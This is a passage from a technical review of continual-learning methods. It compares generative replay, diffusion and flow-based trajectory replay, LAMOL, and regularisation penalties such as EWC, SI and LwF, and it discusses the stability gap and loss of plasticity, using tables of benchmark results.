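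An unconditional generator, which can't produce a particular class on request, has a different problem. It reproduces the class balance it last trained on, so the oldest classes can nearly vanish even if every sample is perfect. Suppose each task adds one class, and each round of training uses as many generated samples as new ones. The first class makes up half of the training mixture during the second task, a quarter during the third and 1/512 during the tenth, when the newest class makes up half.

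*Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues, 2018) describes two solutions. One is to generate more samples as tasks accumulate, which keeps the classes balanced but makes each task slower than the last. The other is to use a class-conditional generator, which takes a class label as an input. With ten old classes and a budget of 1,000 samples, it can produce 100 of each, and the budget never has to grow. It also doesn't need the old solver to label the samples, because each already has the label given to the generator, though that label is wrong if the generator produces a sample of another class. In the paper's tests, unconditional replay was slightly better with plenty of generated samples, but conditional replay was better with a tenth as many.

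### Which generator, and how many samples

*An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning* (Krawczyk and Gepperth, 2024) extended the group's 2022 comparison to more datasets and to sequences with uneven tasks. In both studies, the VAE did better on MNIST, measured by final accuracy over all ten digits.

| Sequence of tasks | VAE | Plain GAN | Wasserstein GAN |
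|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, then 5–9 (2022) | 95.3% | 66.5% | 93.7% |
| 0–8, then 9 (2022) | 93.3% | 10.1% | 69.2% |
| Five tasks of two digits (2024) | 93% | 20% | 88% |
| Ten tasks of one digit (2024) | 83% | 10% | 70% |

The plain GAN often suffered mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. This is especially harmful in replay, because the classifier forgets the classes that the generator leaves out. The Wasserstein version reduced the problem but took longer to train than the VAE. On house numbers learned one digit at a time, an epoch of generator training took 90 seconds, compared with 25 for the VAE. The VAE's images were blurrier, but this did not seem to hurt the classifier.

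Lesort and colleagues, however, had found the plain GAN more stable than the Wasserstein version, and tuning may explain part of the disagreement. A GAN's loss doesn't show when to stop training, so researchers usually choose the number of epochs by checking results on held-out data, but a continual learner has no data from future tasks. A VAE minimises an ordinary loss, so training can stop when the loss levels off, which is one reason Krawczyk and Gepperth recommend it.

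They also compared three rules for the amount of replay. On the fifth task of split MNIST, which has 10,000 new examples and eight old digits, the constant rule generates 10,000 samples. The weighted rule generates the same number but weights their loss four times as heavily as the loss on the new examples. The balanced rule generates 40,000, so that every digit appears equally often. It was the most accurate and the most stable, particularly when tasks differed in size, but it needs more computation with every task. Restarting the generator for each task, rather than continuing from its previous weights, made little difference.

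### Diffusion models as generators

Diffusion models produce much better images than the generators above, so they seemed an obvious choice for replay. They learn to predict the random noise added to training images, and often take a thousand denoising steps to generate a new image. To speed up replay, Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, used a sampler that took only 2 steps on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 10 on CIFAR-10.

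Plain generative replay then failed badly. Each model trained on the slightly smoothed images generated by the previous one as if they were real, so a T-shirt kept its outline from task to task but lost its detail.

Their repair, generative distillation, changes only the training target. The old model still generates an image, and the procedure still adds noise to it to get $x_t$. Plain replay teaches the new model $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that went in, while distillation teaches it to match the old model's own prediction:

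$$\text{replay: } \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{distillation: } \lVert \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

A model shouldn't learn to produce blurry images, but they can still be reasonable inputs for comparing the old and new models' predictions. This comparison requires one more pass through the old network. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) also adds a Fisher penalty, combining a penalty with replay as the trust-region method does.

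### Replaying the path instead of the picture

Generative distillation still has to produce a finished image for every replayed example. *Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this step. It uses flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. A flow model learns a velocity for every point and every time $t$, and following these velocities carries a sample from noise at $t=0$ to an image at $t=1$.

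Trajectory replay picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, runs the old model from noise only as far as $t$, and trains the new model to have the same velocity there. The loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v(x_t,t)-b_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v(x,t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the new model's velocity, $b_{\text{old}}$ is the old model's velocity, and $x_t$ is the point the old model has reached. The second term corresponds to ordinary training on the new task, where $x$ is a point on the straight line from noise $x_0$ to a real example $x_1$.

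On average $t$ is one half, so the method needs half as much simulation. If a full run takes 20 evaluations of the old network, a partial run takes about 10, plus one for the target velocity. The saving over all of training was smaller, a factor of 1.22 to 1.65.

Quality improves for the same reason as in distillation. Following the velocities in a limited number of steps introduces small errors. In ordinary generative replay, the new model learns from images that contain those errors. In trajectory replay, the errors only shift the point at which the two models are compared, and the target at that point is still the old model's exact velocity.

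Palma and colleagues also prove that the $v$ minimising the loss is, at any point, an average of the old and new velocities, weighted by $\lambda$ and by how densely each model's paths pass through that point. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where old paths are three times as dense as new ones, the average is three quarters old velocity and one quarter new. The resulting model generates a mixture in which old data make up a share $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=k/(k+1)$ after $k$ tasks therefore gives every task an equal share, whereas a constant $\lambda$ makes the shares of older tasks shrink geometrically.

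The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images, with lower values being better. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were split into five tasks, and ImageNet-100 into three. For the flow models, $\lambda$ was chosen on validation data.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
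| Diffusion, no protection | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
| Diffusion, generative replay | 184.9 | 84.3 | 106.3 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Flow, generative replay | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Flow, trajectory replay | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |

With diffusion models, plain generative replay gave worse images than no protection against forgetting on the first two of three datasets. Trajectory replay came closest to joint training on all three. On microscope images of cells from three experiments run weeks apart, the improvement was largest for the oldest experiment, where the FID was near 40 with trajectory replay and about 71 with generative replay.

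This removes only one source of error. If the old model has learned a task imperfectly, its velocities are wrong, and the new model learns those errors. Palma and colleagues say that such errors may compound over long sequences, and five tasks are too few to show whether they do.

### A language model as its own generator

A language model needs no separate generator because it can generate text itself. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used this approach with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They wrote every task as a passage of context, a question and an answer. In sentiment analysis, for example, the context is a film review and the question is whether the review is positive or negative.

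The model trains on each example both to produce the answer from the context and question, and to generate the whole example from a special marker. The second loss is weighted a quarter as much as the first. Before a new task, the model uses the marker to generate examples of the old tasks, and a filter drops the 0.5% to 1% that don't contain exactly one answer. The model then trains on the remaining examples together with the new data. The number of generated examples is a fraction $\gamma$ of the new task's size.

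Old tasks fade here just as old classes did. With $\gamma=0.01$, the first task makes up about 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues fixed this by giving each task its own marker, so that each of the $t-1$ old tasks gets the same number of generated examples, $\gamma/(t-1)$ times the size of the new task. For a third task of 10,000 examples and $\gamma=0.2$, that is 1,000 generated examples for each old task.

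The markers don't always work. Some examples generated from the reading-comprehension marker were film reviews. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) tries to tie the examples more closely to their markers, and *Lifelong Language Knowledge Distillation* (2020) adds distillation to the method.

The generated content could also be wildly false. One history passage has the Gaddafi family moving to Egypt in 1856. This may not matter much when the task is to find the answer in a given passage, since the skill is the same whether or not the passage is true, but it would matter a great deal for a model that has to retain facts.

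Sun and colleagues also replaced the generated examples with real ones to measure how much using generated examples lowered the score. On five tasks, with $\gamma=0.2$ and a marker for each task, the average score was 76.0 with real examples and 74.3 with generated ones. With the tasks in reverse order, the scores were 78.2 and 76.9. Using only 5% of the real data gave 74.5 in the original order and 75.9 in the reverse order. Their conclusion that 5% of real data beats 20% of generated data therefore holds narrowly in the original order and fails in the reverse order.

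### Does the problem just move to the generator?

Critics object that generative replay only moves the forgetting from the classifier to the generator. The generator is also a neural network that learns tasks in sequence, and modelling what images look like is usually harder than classifying them.

Van de Ven and colleagues replied in 2020 that replay can work even when the replayed samples are few or poor. On split MNIST, one replayed sample for every 128 new ones was enough to beat every method without replay in the class-incremental setting. Shrinking the generator's hidden layers to ten units made its digits visibly bad but lowered accuracy only moderately. They explain these results by arguing that retaining a skill is much easier than learning it. When they reset the network before every task, so that it had to relearn the old digits from the replayed samples, the same weak replay was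 no longer enough. This agrees with Verwimp and colleagues' finding that replayed examples mainly keep the weights in a region they already occupy.

That reply works for handwritten digits, but only up to a point. In the same experiments, the performance of standard generative replay declined rapidly after about 15 tasks in a sequence of 100 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. On CIFAR-100 photographs split into ten tasks, it did worse than training with no protection against forgetting, even when the network was told which task it faced.

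Van de Ven and colleagues addressed this by replaying features instead of images. The early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into a more abstract description, and the generator only has to imitate that description. The early layers must then stay fixed, or the replayed features would go out of date, so they trained these layers beforehand on CIFAR-10 and froze them. They also merged the generator into the classifier, gave each class its own region of the generator's code, switched off a different random set of the generator's neurons for each class, and used soft labels. When they removed these parts one at a time, they found that feature replay contributed most and that all the parts except the merger were needed for the full result. The best version, which also used synaptic intelligence, still reached only about 34% accuracy on the hundred classes, well below joint training.

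Features may not be easier to model than pixels. Krawczyk and Gepperth (2024) used feature replay for house numbers and CIFAR-10, and a buffer of 50 stored examples per class beat every generator. On house numbers split into five tasks, the buffer reached 78%, against 54% for the VAE. They suggest that features are harder for a generator to capture. This doesn't contradict van de Ven and colleagues, who compared generated features with generated pixels, whereas Krawczyk and Gepperth compared generated features with real ones. Krawczyk and Gepperth's feature vectors also had 2,048 numbers, against 3,072 for the original images, so the generators had only a third fewer values to model.

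Freezing the early layers provides part of the stability, but it also reduces plasticity. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that fixed layers probably limit what the network can learn from images unlike those it was trained on beforehand, and Krawczyk and Gepperth found that features learned on one dataset can be inadequate for another.

Freezing layers is one way to keep errors from compounding. If the features of a class never change, a summary recorded once stays valid, and no later generator has to relearn it. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) takes this approach and represents each class by several prototypes in feature space. A generator pretrained on a vast dataset can have a similar advantage. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) describes SDDGR, which replays images from a pretrained text-to-image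 model. That model can already generate images of cats, for example, so it doesn't have to learn them from an earlier generator.

No such model is likely to have been trained on a particular hospital's scans or a company's network traffic. The objection is therefore strongest for specialised and private data, which organisations are also least likely to be allowed to store.

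## Which methods forget least

An organisation that is not allowed to store its old data and has no good generator for it can still use a regularisation penalty. How much more its model forgets than it would with replay depends mainly on whether the model is given the identity of the task.

### The same methods in three settings

In 2019 van de Ven and Tolias tested the main methods on split MNIST in all three settings, using the same small network throughout. They trained on each of the five tasks for 2,000 steps with batches of 128 images, and generative replay added 128 generated images to each batch. iCaRL could store up to 2,000 images. The table shows final average accuracy over 20 runs.

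| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence (SI) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
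| iCaRL | – | – | 94.6% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

When the model was given the task identity at test time, every method came within about one point of joint training. In the class-incremental setting, EWC and SI did no better than fine-tuning, and only the methods that replayed digits from earlier tasks exceeded 90% accuracy.

Several earlier studies had found that EWC fails even in the task-incremental setting. Van de Ven and Tolias got a good result by searching a much wider range of penalty strengths and choosing values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They explain that these large values were needed because telling two digits apart is so easy that the Fisher information is tiny by the end of training.

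A penalty can work on some sets of tasks even when the model isn't told which task it faces. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested ten shuffled-pixel versions of MNIST. When the model had to name the digit but not the shuffle, EWC reached 94.3% and SI 95.3%, against 78.5% for fine-tuning and 97.6% for joint training. When it had to name the shuffle as well, EWC fell to 25.0% and SI to 29.3%, while generative replay reached 92.2%. LwF scored 72.6% when only the digit was required, which is worse than fine-tuning, presumably because differently shuffled images have little in common.

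*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), the journal version of this work, added experience replay and a harder benchmark. The benchmark split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, with a new random split for each of ten runs. The network's early layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and kept frozen. The replay buffer held 100 images per class.

| Method, on split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
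|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| SI | 74.8% | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| LwF | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Plain replay | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Generative replay of images | 71.4% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Generative replay of features | 79.1% | 30.3% | 25.8% |
| iCaRL | – | – | 37.8% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

Plain replay beat every regularisation penalty in the two harder settings, but it needed a lot of old data. A hundred images per class is a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set, but under 2% of the MNIST one. Even with that much data, class-incremental replay on CIFAR-100 scored 12 points below joint training.

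LwF's ranking depends partly on the weight given to its penalty. Van de Ven and colleagues used a lower weight than earlier work had, which substantially improved LwF's results on CIFAR-100. They add that giving replayed data less weight would also help several replay methods on CIFAR-100 but hurt them on MNIST.

In the task-incremental column, the more informative comparison is with ten smaller networks, one per task, that together have the same total number of weights. They cannot forget, and they reached 76.8%. EWC, SI and plain replay all scored slightly lower, and only LwF and feature replay scored higher.

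### Classes that never appear together

Regularisation penalties would fail in class-incremental learning even if they protected the old tasks perfectly. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give the example of a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, then white dogs from black dogs. Colour alone solves both tasks. A penalty can preserve that skill completely, but the network still can't tell a white cat from a white dog, because neither task required it to learn the difference.

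They also give a numerical example. A classifier scores each class by the dot product of the input with that class's weights, and picks the highest score. Task 1 has the point (−1, 1) in class 0 and (1, 1) in class 1, and the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them. Task 2 has (0, −2) in class 2 and (−3, −2) in class 3, and the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3) separate those. The old weights never change, so nothing has been forgotten. These are all the scores:

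| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), truly class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1), truly class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2), truly class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2), truly class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The model gets every point right when it is given the task and compares only two columns, but gets every point wrong when it has to compare all four.

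Training the new classes against the old ones would fix the bottom two rows, since the new points are available, but it can't fix the top two and tends to make them worse. On a new image, the gradient of the loss with respect to an old class's score is the probability the network gives that class, which is always positive. Every training step therefore lowers the old classes' scores, and without old images no step raises them again. The network ends up choosing among the newest classes, which gives 20% accuracy on split MNIST. A very strong penalty can counteract this, but it also keeps the network from learning the new classes.

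In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), weight penalties failed in the class-incremental setting even though the network had a pretrained encoder whose features were already good enough for the task.

Van de Ven and Tolias concluded in 2019 that replay seemed to be required. The 2022 comparison weakened that conclusion, because a method called the generative classifier did better without replay. It trains a small generative model for each class and assigns an image to the class whose model finds it most probable. Each model trains once and then stays fixed, so the classes are compared only at test time. On class-incremental CIFAR-100 it reached 46.8%, nine percentage points above plain replay, without storing any images.

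Lesort and colleagues show that a penalty can't ensure the right comparison between old and new classes, but not that the comparison must always be wrong. Some recent results are well above the floor. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, EWC with the flipped logits of Liu and Chang scored 63.75, against 32.82 for ordinary EWC and 58.56 for iCaRL with 20 stored images per old class. It also beat iCaRL in the other two configurations they tried. This is the best evidence so far that a penalty can replace a small buffer, though Liu and Chang call the method a competitive baseline and do not claim it is state of the art.

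Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, also avoid replay. Their method freezes the most important weights, applies a penalty to their neighbours, and leaves the rest free. At test time it drops the output layer and compares the image's features with the mean and spread of each class. They report 59.3% on class-incremental CIFAR-10, against 19.5% for both online EWC and SI.

That gap is misleading. The 59.3% is an average incremental accuracy, the mean of the accuracies measured after each task, while the baselines come from other papers. A network that recognises only its two newest classes would score about 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% after each of the five tasks, averaging about 46%. The 19.5% baseline is close to the 20% score after the fifth task, so it is almost certainly a final accuracy rather than an average.

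In a more reliable comparison within the paper, a classifier that estimates a separate spread for each class scored 17.75 points higher than one that assumes a shared spread, using the same network features. Aldaajani and colleagues infer that much of the loss in class-incremental learning comes from the classifier rather than from damaged features, which agrees with the cats and dogs example.

### When the model knows the task

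Penalties look much better in a large task-incremental study. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 methods on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, split at random into ten tasks of 20 classes. Training ran for up to 70 passes over each task's data.

The replay buffer was set at 4,500 images so that it would take about as much memory as the importance values that EWC and SI store. This left about 22 images per class at the end of the sequence. The network had 3.5 million weights, so storing one four-byte importance value per weight takes 14 megabytes. The same memory allows about 3.1 kilobytes per image, which is enough for a compressed image but only a quarter of the size of an uncompressed one, so the comparison favours replay, if anything.

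Forgetting in the table is backward transfer with its sign flipped, so a negative value means that old tasks improved.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 21.3% | 26.9 |
| SI | 33.9% | 15.8 |
| Plain replay | 37.3% | 9.2 |
| LwF | 41.9% | 3.1 |
| EWC | 42.4% | 7.5 |
| Memory aware synapses | 46.9% | 1.6 |
| iCaRL | 47.3% | −1.1 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0 |
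| Joint training | 55.7% | – |

Memory Aware Synapses is a weight penalty like EWC, but it measures each weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's output, so it needs no labels. PackNet gives each task its own share of the weights and freezes them afterwards. It cannot forget, but it needs the task's identity to choose the right weights.

EWC and LwF beat plain replay by about five points without keeping any old images, and memory aware synapses came within half a point of iCaRL. iCaRL beat plain replay by ten points, although both stored the same number of images. How a method used its buffer therefore mattered about as much here as whether it had one.

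The smaller gaps are less certain because the study reports single scores without error bars. When De Lange and colleagues doubled the buffer of gradient episodic memory (GEM), its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 41.8%, a change large enough to reorder much of the middle of the table. They suggest that the randomly chosen images happened to be less representative.

Two other test sequences were less tidy, one made up of plant and animal photographs with very uneven tasks and the other of eight unrelated recognition problems. The methods no longer all did well on these, and those like PackNet did best.

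### Setting the strength without looking back

The usual way to set a penalty's strength is to try several values on the whole sequence and keep the best. This requires held-out data from old tasks. It also means that, in a ten-task sequence, the strength used during task 2 depends on results from tasks 3 to 10, which have not arrived yet. De Lange and colleagues warn that such results can be too optimistic to reproduce in real use.

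Their rule uses only the new task's data:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the new task with several learning rates, ignoring the old tasks. Record the best accuracy on the new task's held-out data.
2. Train the real network with that learning rate and the protection set very high.
3. If the accuracy is more than 20% below the recorded best, halve the strength and train again. Repeat until it is close enough.
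4. Carry the reduced strength over to the next task.

Suppose fine-tuning reaches 50% accuracy on the task, so the method has to reach 40%. A strength of 400 gives 33%, 200 gives 38% and 100 gives 41%, so the rule stops at 100. The rule never measures forgetting. It is based on the assumption that the best choice is the strongest protection that still lets the network learn the task.

This makes the comparison fairer, but the 20% is still a choice about how much new learning to give up for stability. A stricter tolerance would have weakened every penalty and increased forgetting. The rule also suits some methods better than others. For example, starting from a very high strength compensates for the tiny importance values that EWC often computes. De Lange and colleagues say memory aware synapses outperformed EWC and SI because it is less sensitive to the exact strength.

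### The size of the network

EWC's advantage over replay also depends on the network. De Lange and colleagues repeated the random-order experiment with smaller and larger networks, keeping the buffer at 4,500 images.

| Network | EWC | LwF | Plain replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.6 million weights | 45.1% | 44.1% | 39.6% |
| Base, 3.5 million | 42.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Wide, 9.0 million | 31.1% | 46.8% | 39.3% |
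| Deep, 6.6 million | 29.1% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

EWC beat plain replay on the two smaller networks and lost to it on the two larger ones. On the wide network, EWC lost even though its importance values took more memory than the replay buffer. LwF matched or beat plain replay on all four networks, but every task in this comparison consisted of similar photographs, which suits LwF.

*Layers Matter* (2026) found the same reversal with newer networks. On split CIFAR-100, experience replay beat EWC on two ResNets, a widely used type of deep image network, with buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images. On a small convolutional network trained from scratch, every version of EWC beat replay at every buffer size. The best version on the small network, which varies the penalty strength by layer, reached 59.8%. Adding a buffer of 500 images to this version helped on the ResNets but lowered the score on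 the small network to 57.4%. The scores are far too high for EWC in a class-incremental test, so the model must have known which task each image came from.

Other training choices can change the ranking as much as the method does. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised SI from 33.9% to 43.2% on the base network and left EWC almost unchanged. In a table that Aldaajani and colleagues compiled for ten task-incremental Tiny ImageNet tasks, online EWC has 19.2%, less than half of what De Lange and colleagues measured, and iCaRL has 31.6%, about two thirds of what they measured. Dark experience replay is ahead of both with 51.8%. Because results on the same benchmark differ this much between studies, only comparisons within one study are useful for judging which method forgets less.

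### The stability gap

All the scores so far were measured at the end of a task, so they miss a drop in accuracy during training. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) tested the network after every training step. With experience replay, accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began, then mostly recovered. The paper calls this the stability gap.

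One measure of forgetting is the lowest accuracy each old task had at any step since the network learned it, averaged over the old tasks. In a class-incremental sequence of 20 tasks, replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9%, but the average low point was 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps gave a low point of 3.6%, so infrequent tests miss part of the drop. The gap between final accuracy and the low point grows when tasks differ more. When digits were rotated by 80 degrees between tasks instead of 10, the final average fell by 6.6 points, while the low point fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

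The two-weight model shows why this happens even with perfect replay. Replaying task A's only example in this model is the same as joint training, but with a step size of 0.5, the output for task A still drops from its correct value of 1 to .75. It then climbs back to 1 through .875, .875, .91 and .92 as the weights approach (0, 1).

At the first step, the model already gets the stored example right, so that example's gradient is zero and only task B changes the weights. The stored example starts to affect the weights once the model's output for it is wrong, so replay works partly by relearning what the first steps damaged. Smaller steps reduce the drop in this output, but even with infinitely small steps it falls to about .86.

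Regularisation penalties also fail to protect old tasks at the start of training on a new one. The EWC and SI penalties have zero slope at the old weights, where that training begins. LwF compares the network with a copy of its old self, and at the first step the two are identical. De Lange and colleagues saw old-task accuracy drop with all three methods. They thought GEM might avoid the drop because it checks only the angle between the old and new gradients, not their size. On split MNIST, however, GEM's drop was larger than that of plain replay, and they did not determine why.

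A better buffer or generator won't remove the stability gap, the sudden drop in performance when training on a new task begins. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) kept all the old data and replayed it in full, and performance still dropped severely at the start of each new task. The training objective was correct in that experiment, so the drop comes from the path gradient descent takes to optimise it. *Chunking* (2023) found sudden drops even when the kind of data stayed the same and the data only arrived in separate portions. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists further cases, including the continued pretraining of language models. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) showed the gap in agents that learn by reward, a field that had also measured forgetting mostly at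 the end of tasks.

The gap matters when people use the model while it is training. A spam filter that trains overnight on a copy and replaces the old version in the morning never exposes its users to the drop, but a robot that learns while it works does. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the data stream could switch tasks on purpose to cause the drop.

### A test that would settle it

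We still lack a measurement of how many stored images per class replay needs to match each regularisation penalty. A study could find this by comparing replay with buffers of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 images per class against EWC, LwF and the corrected versions of EWC. It would need tasks of equal size, a small and a large network trained from scratch, both the task- and class-incremental settings, and several runs of each. It would have to set the strength of every method, including the weight on replayed data, using the current task alone. Measuring accuracy after every step would show whether the method with the highest final accuracy also has the smallest drop.

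Results differ widely on how many stored images a penalty can replace. In task-incremental Tiny ImageNet with a small or medium network, EWC outperformed replay with 22 stored images per class. In the 2019 experiments with tiny memories, which were also task-incremental but used a single pass over the data, replaying one image per class beat EWC by 15 points. In class-incremental learning, ordinary EWC barely helped, while Liu and Chang's version beat iCaRL with 20 images per class. If Liu and Chang's result holds up on equal tasks and a network trained from scratch, a penalty can replace a modest buffer even without task labels at test time. Otherwise, penalties can replace old data only with those labels.

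## Which methods still learn new tasks well

The methods also differ in how much new learning they give up to protect old tasks.

A network can learn a new task poorly for two reasons. Its protection against forgetting may hold it back, because a regularisation penalty pulls the weights towards their old values and replay uses part of each training step for old examples. Or long training may have damaged its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Turning off the protection doesn't repair this damage.

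To separate the two causes, one could train two copies of the network on the new task, one with the protection and one without, along with a freshly initialised network. If the fresh network reaches 80%, the unprotected copy 74% and the protected copy 65%, then loss of plasticity accounts for 6 points and the protection for 9. Learning accuracy measures only the protected copy's 65%, so it combines the two losses.

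### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) isolated the loss of plasticity by using no protection against forgetting. They trained a network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes after another, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was little better than that of a linear model with no hidden layers, or worse, at every step size.

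In their CIFAR-100 experiment, a network received five new classes at a time and kept training on all the images of the earlier classes. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The network in effect had an unlimited replay buffer, so replaying old data does not by itself preserve plasticity.

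Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the floor's friction held constant, the robot's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

In these experiments, many of the network's hidden units became dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Many of the remaining units became similar to each other, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

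Continual backpropagation, the proposed remedy, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. It scores a unit by the size of its output times the summed sizes of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and a dormant unit scores 0. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. It can't replace the new unit until a grace period has passed. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

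L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero, also worked well on the ImageNet pairs, where the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. So a penalty can help a network keep learning or hinder it, depending on where it pulls the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead pulls them towards the values that solved the old tasks.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary continual learning. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks. Most comparisons of forgetting use between 5 and 20. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a small language model learned maths problems, short programs and question answering in turn, with no protection. Its loss of plasticity was limited, with the later tasks only mildly harder to fit.

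*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) attributes part of the loss of plasticity to benchmarks that switch tasks abruptly. It shows that a network can keep its plasticity when the data change gradually, and that blending each task into the next reduces the loss even when the real switch is abrupt. Gradual change may not always be enough, though, because the ant lost its ability to walk even when the floor stayed the same and only its own behaviour changed the data.

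Another remedy adjusts the effective learning rate, roughly how far a step moves the weights relative to their size, rather than the units themselves. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that plasticity loss is milder if this rate does not decay too far, and that raising it again can restore much of the useful learning seen early in training.

### Accuracy after ten examples

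*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, from June 2026, compares how well protected networks adapt when data are scarce. After each task in a sequence, the procedure saves the network, trains a copy for ten gradient steps on up to ten examples of another task, and tests the copy on that task. This measures plasticity when the network has not yet been trained on the task being tested.

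The study used five sequences:

| Sequence | Tasks | Classes per task |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits in pairs | 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 in random groups | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 in random groups | 20 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 in groups of related classes | 20 | 5 |
| MNIST digits, turned a further 20 degrees each time | 20 | 10 |

Accuracy just after full training on a task, the usual measure, was about the same for every method, so protection would have seemed not to impair new learning. Accuracy after ten examples differed clearly between methods. EWC adapted well on the five digit pairs but much worse on the longer sequences. Its accuracy on future tasks fell after the first few, even on the rotated digits, where the tasks have a lot in common. Plain replay and dark experience replay, each with a buffer of 500 examples, improved slightly over the 20-task sequences. Sequential fine-tuning, which has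 no protection, remained competitive throughout.

EWC probably declined because its penalty kept the network's features close to those of the early tasks, which made them less useful for learning a new task from only ten examples. The penalty grew stiffer with each task because the study did not decay old importances, but the network could still learn a new task from plenty of data, since EWC matched the other methods after full training. The study used one penalty strength for all the sequences, so we don't know whether a weaker penalty, or one that fades, would have avoided the decline.

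The study also reports that replay *slowed* adaptation compared with fine-tuning, using a new measure called per-shot plasticity. This rescales each model's loss so that its worst value is 1 and its best is 0, then takes the average height of the curve from zero to ten examples. Lower is better. The rescaling removes differences in how good the models are, and this can reverse the ranking. Consider two invented models:

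| Model | Loss after 0, 5 and 10 examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | .25 |
| B | 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 | .47 |

Model B is better after five examples and far better after ten, but A gets the better per-shot score because all of its tiny improvement comes early. In the same study, EWC had some of the best per-shot scores on sequences whose tasks overlap, despite its poor accuracy after ten examples. I would therefore trust the accuracies more than the per-shot scores.

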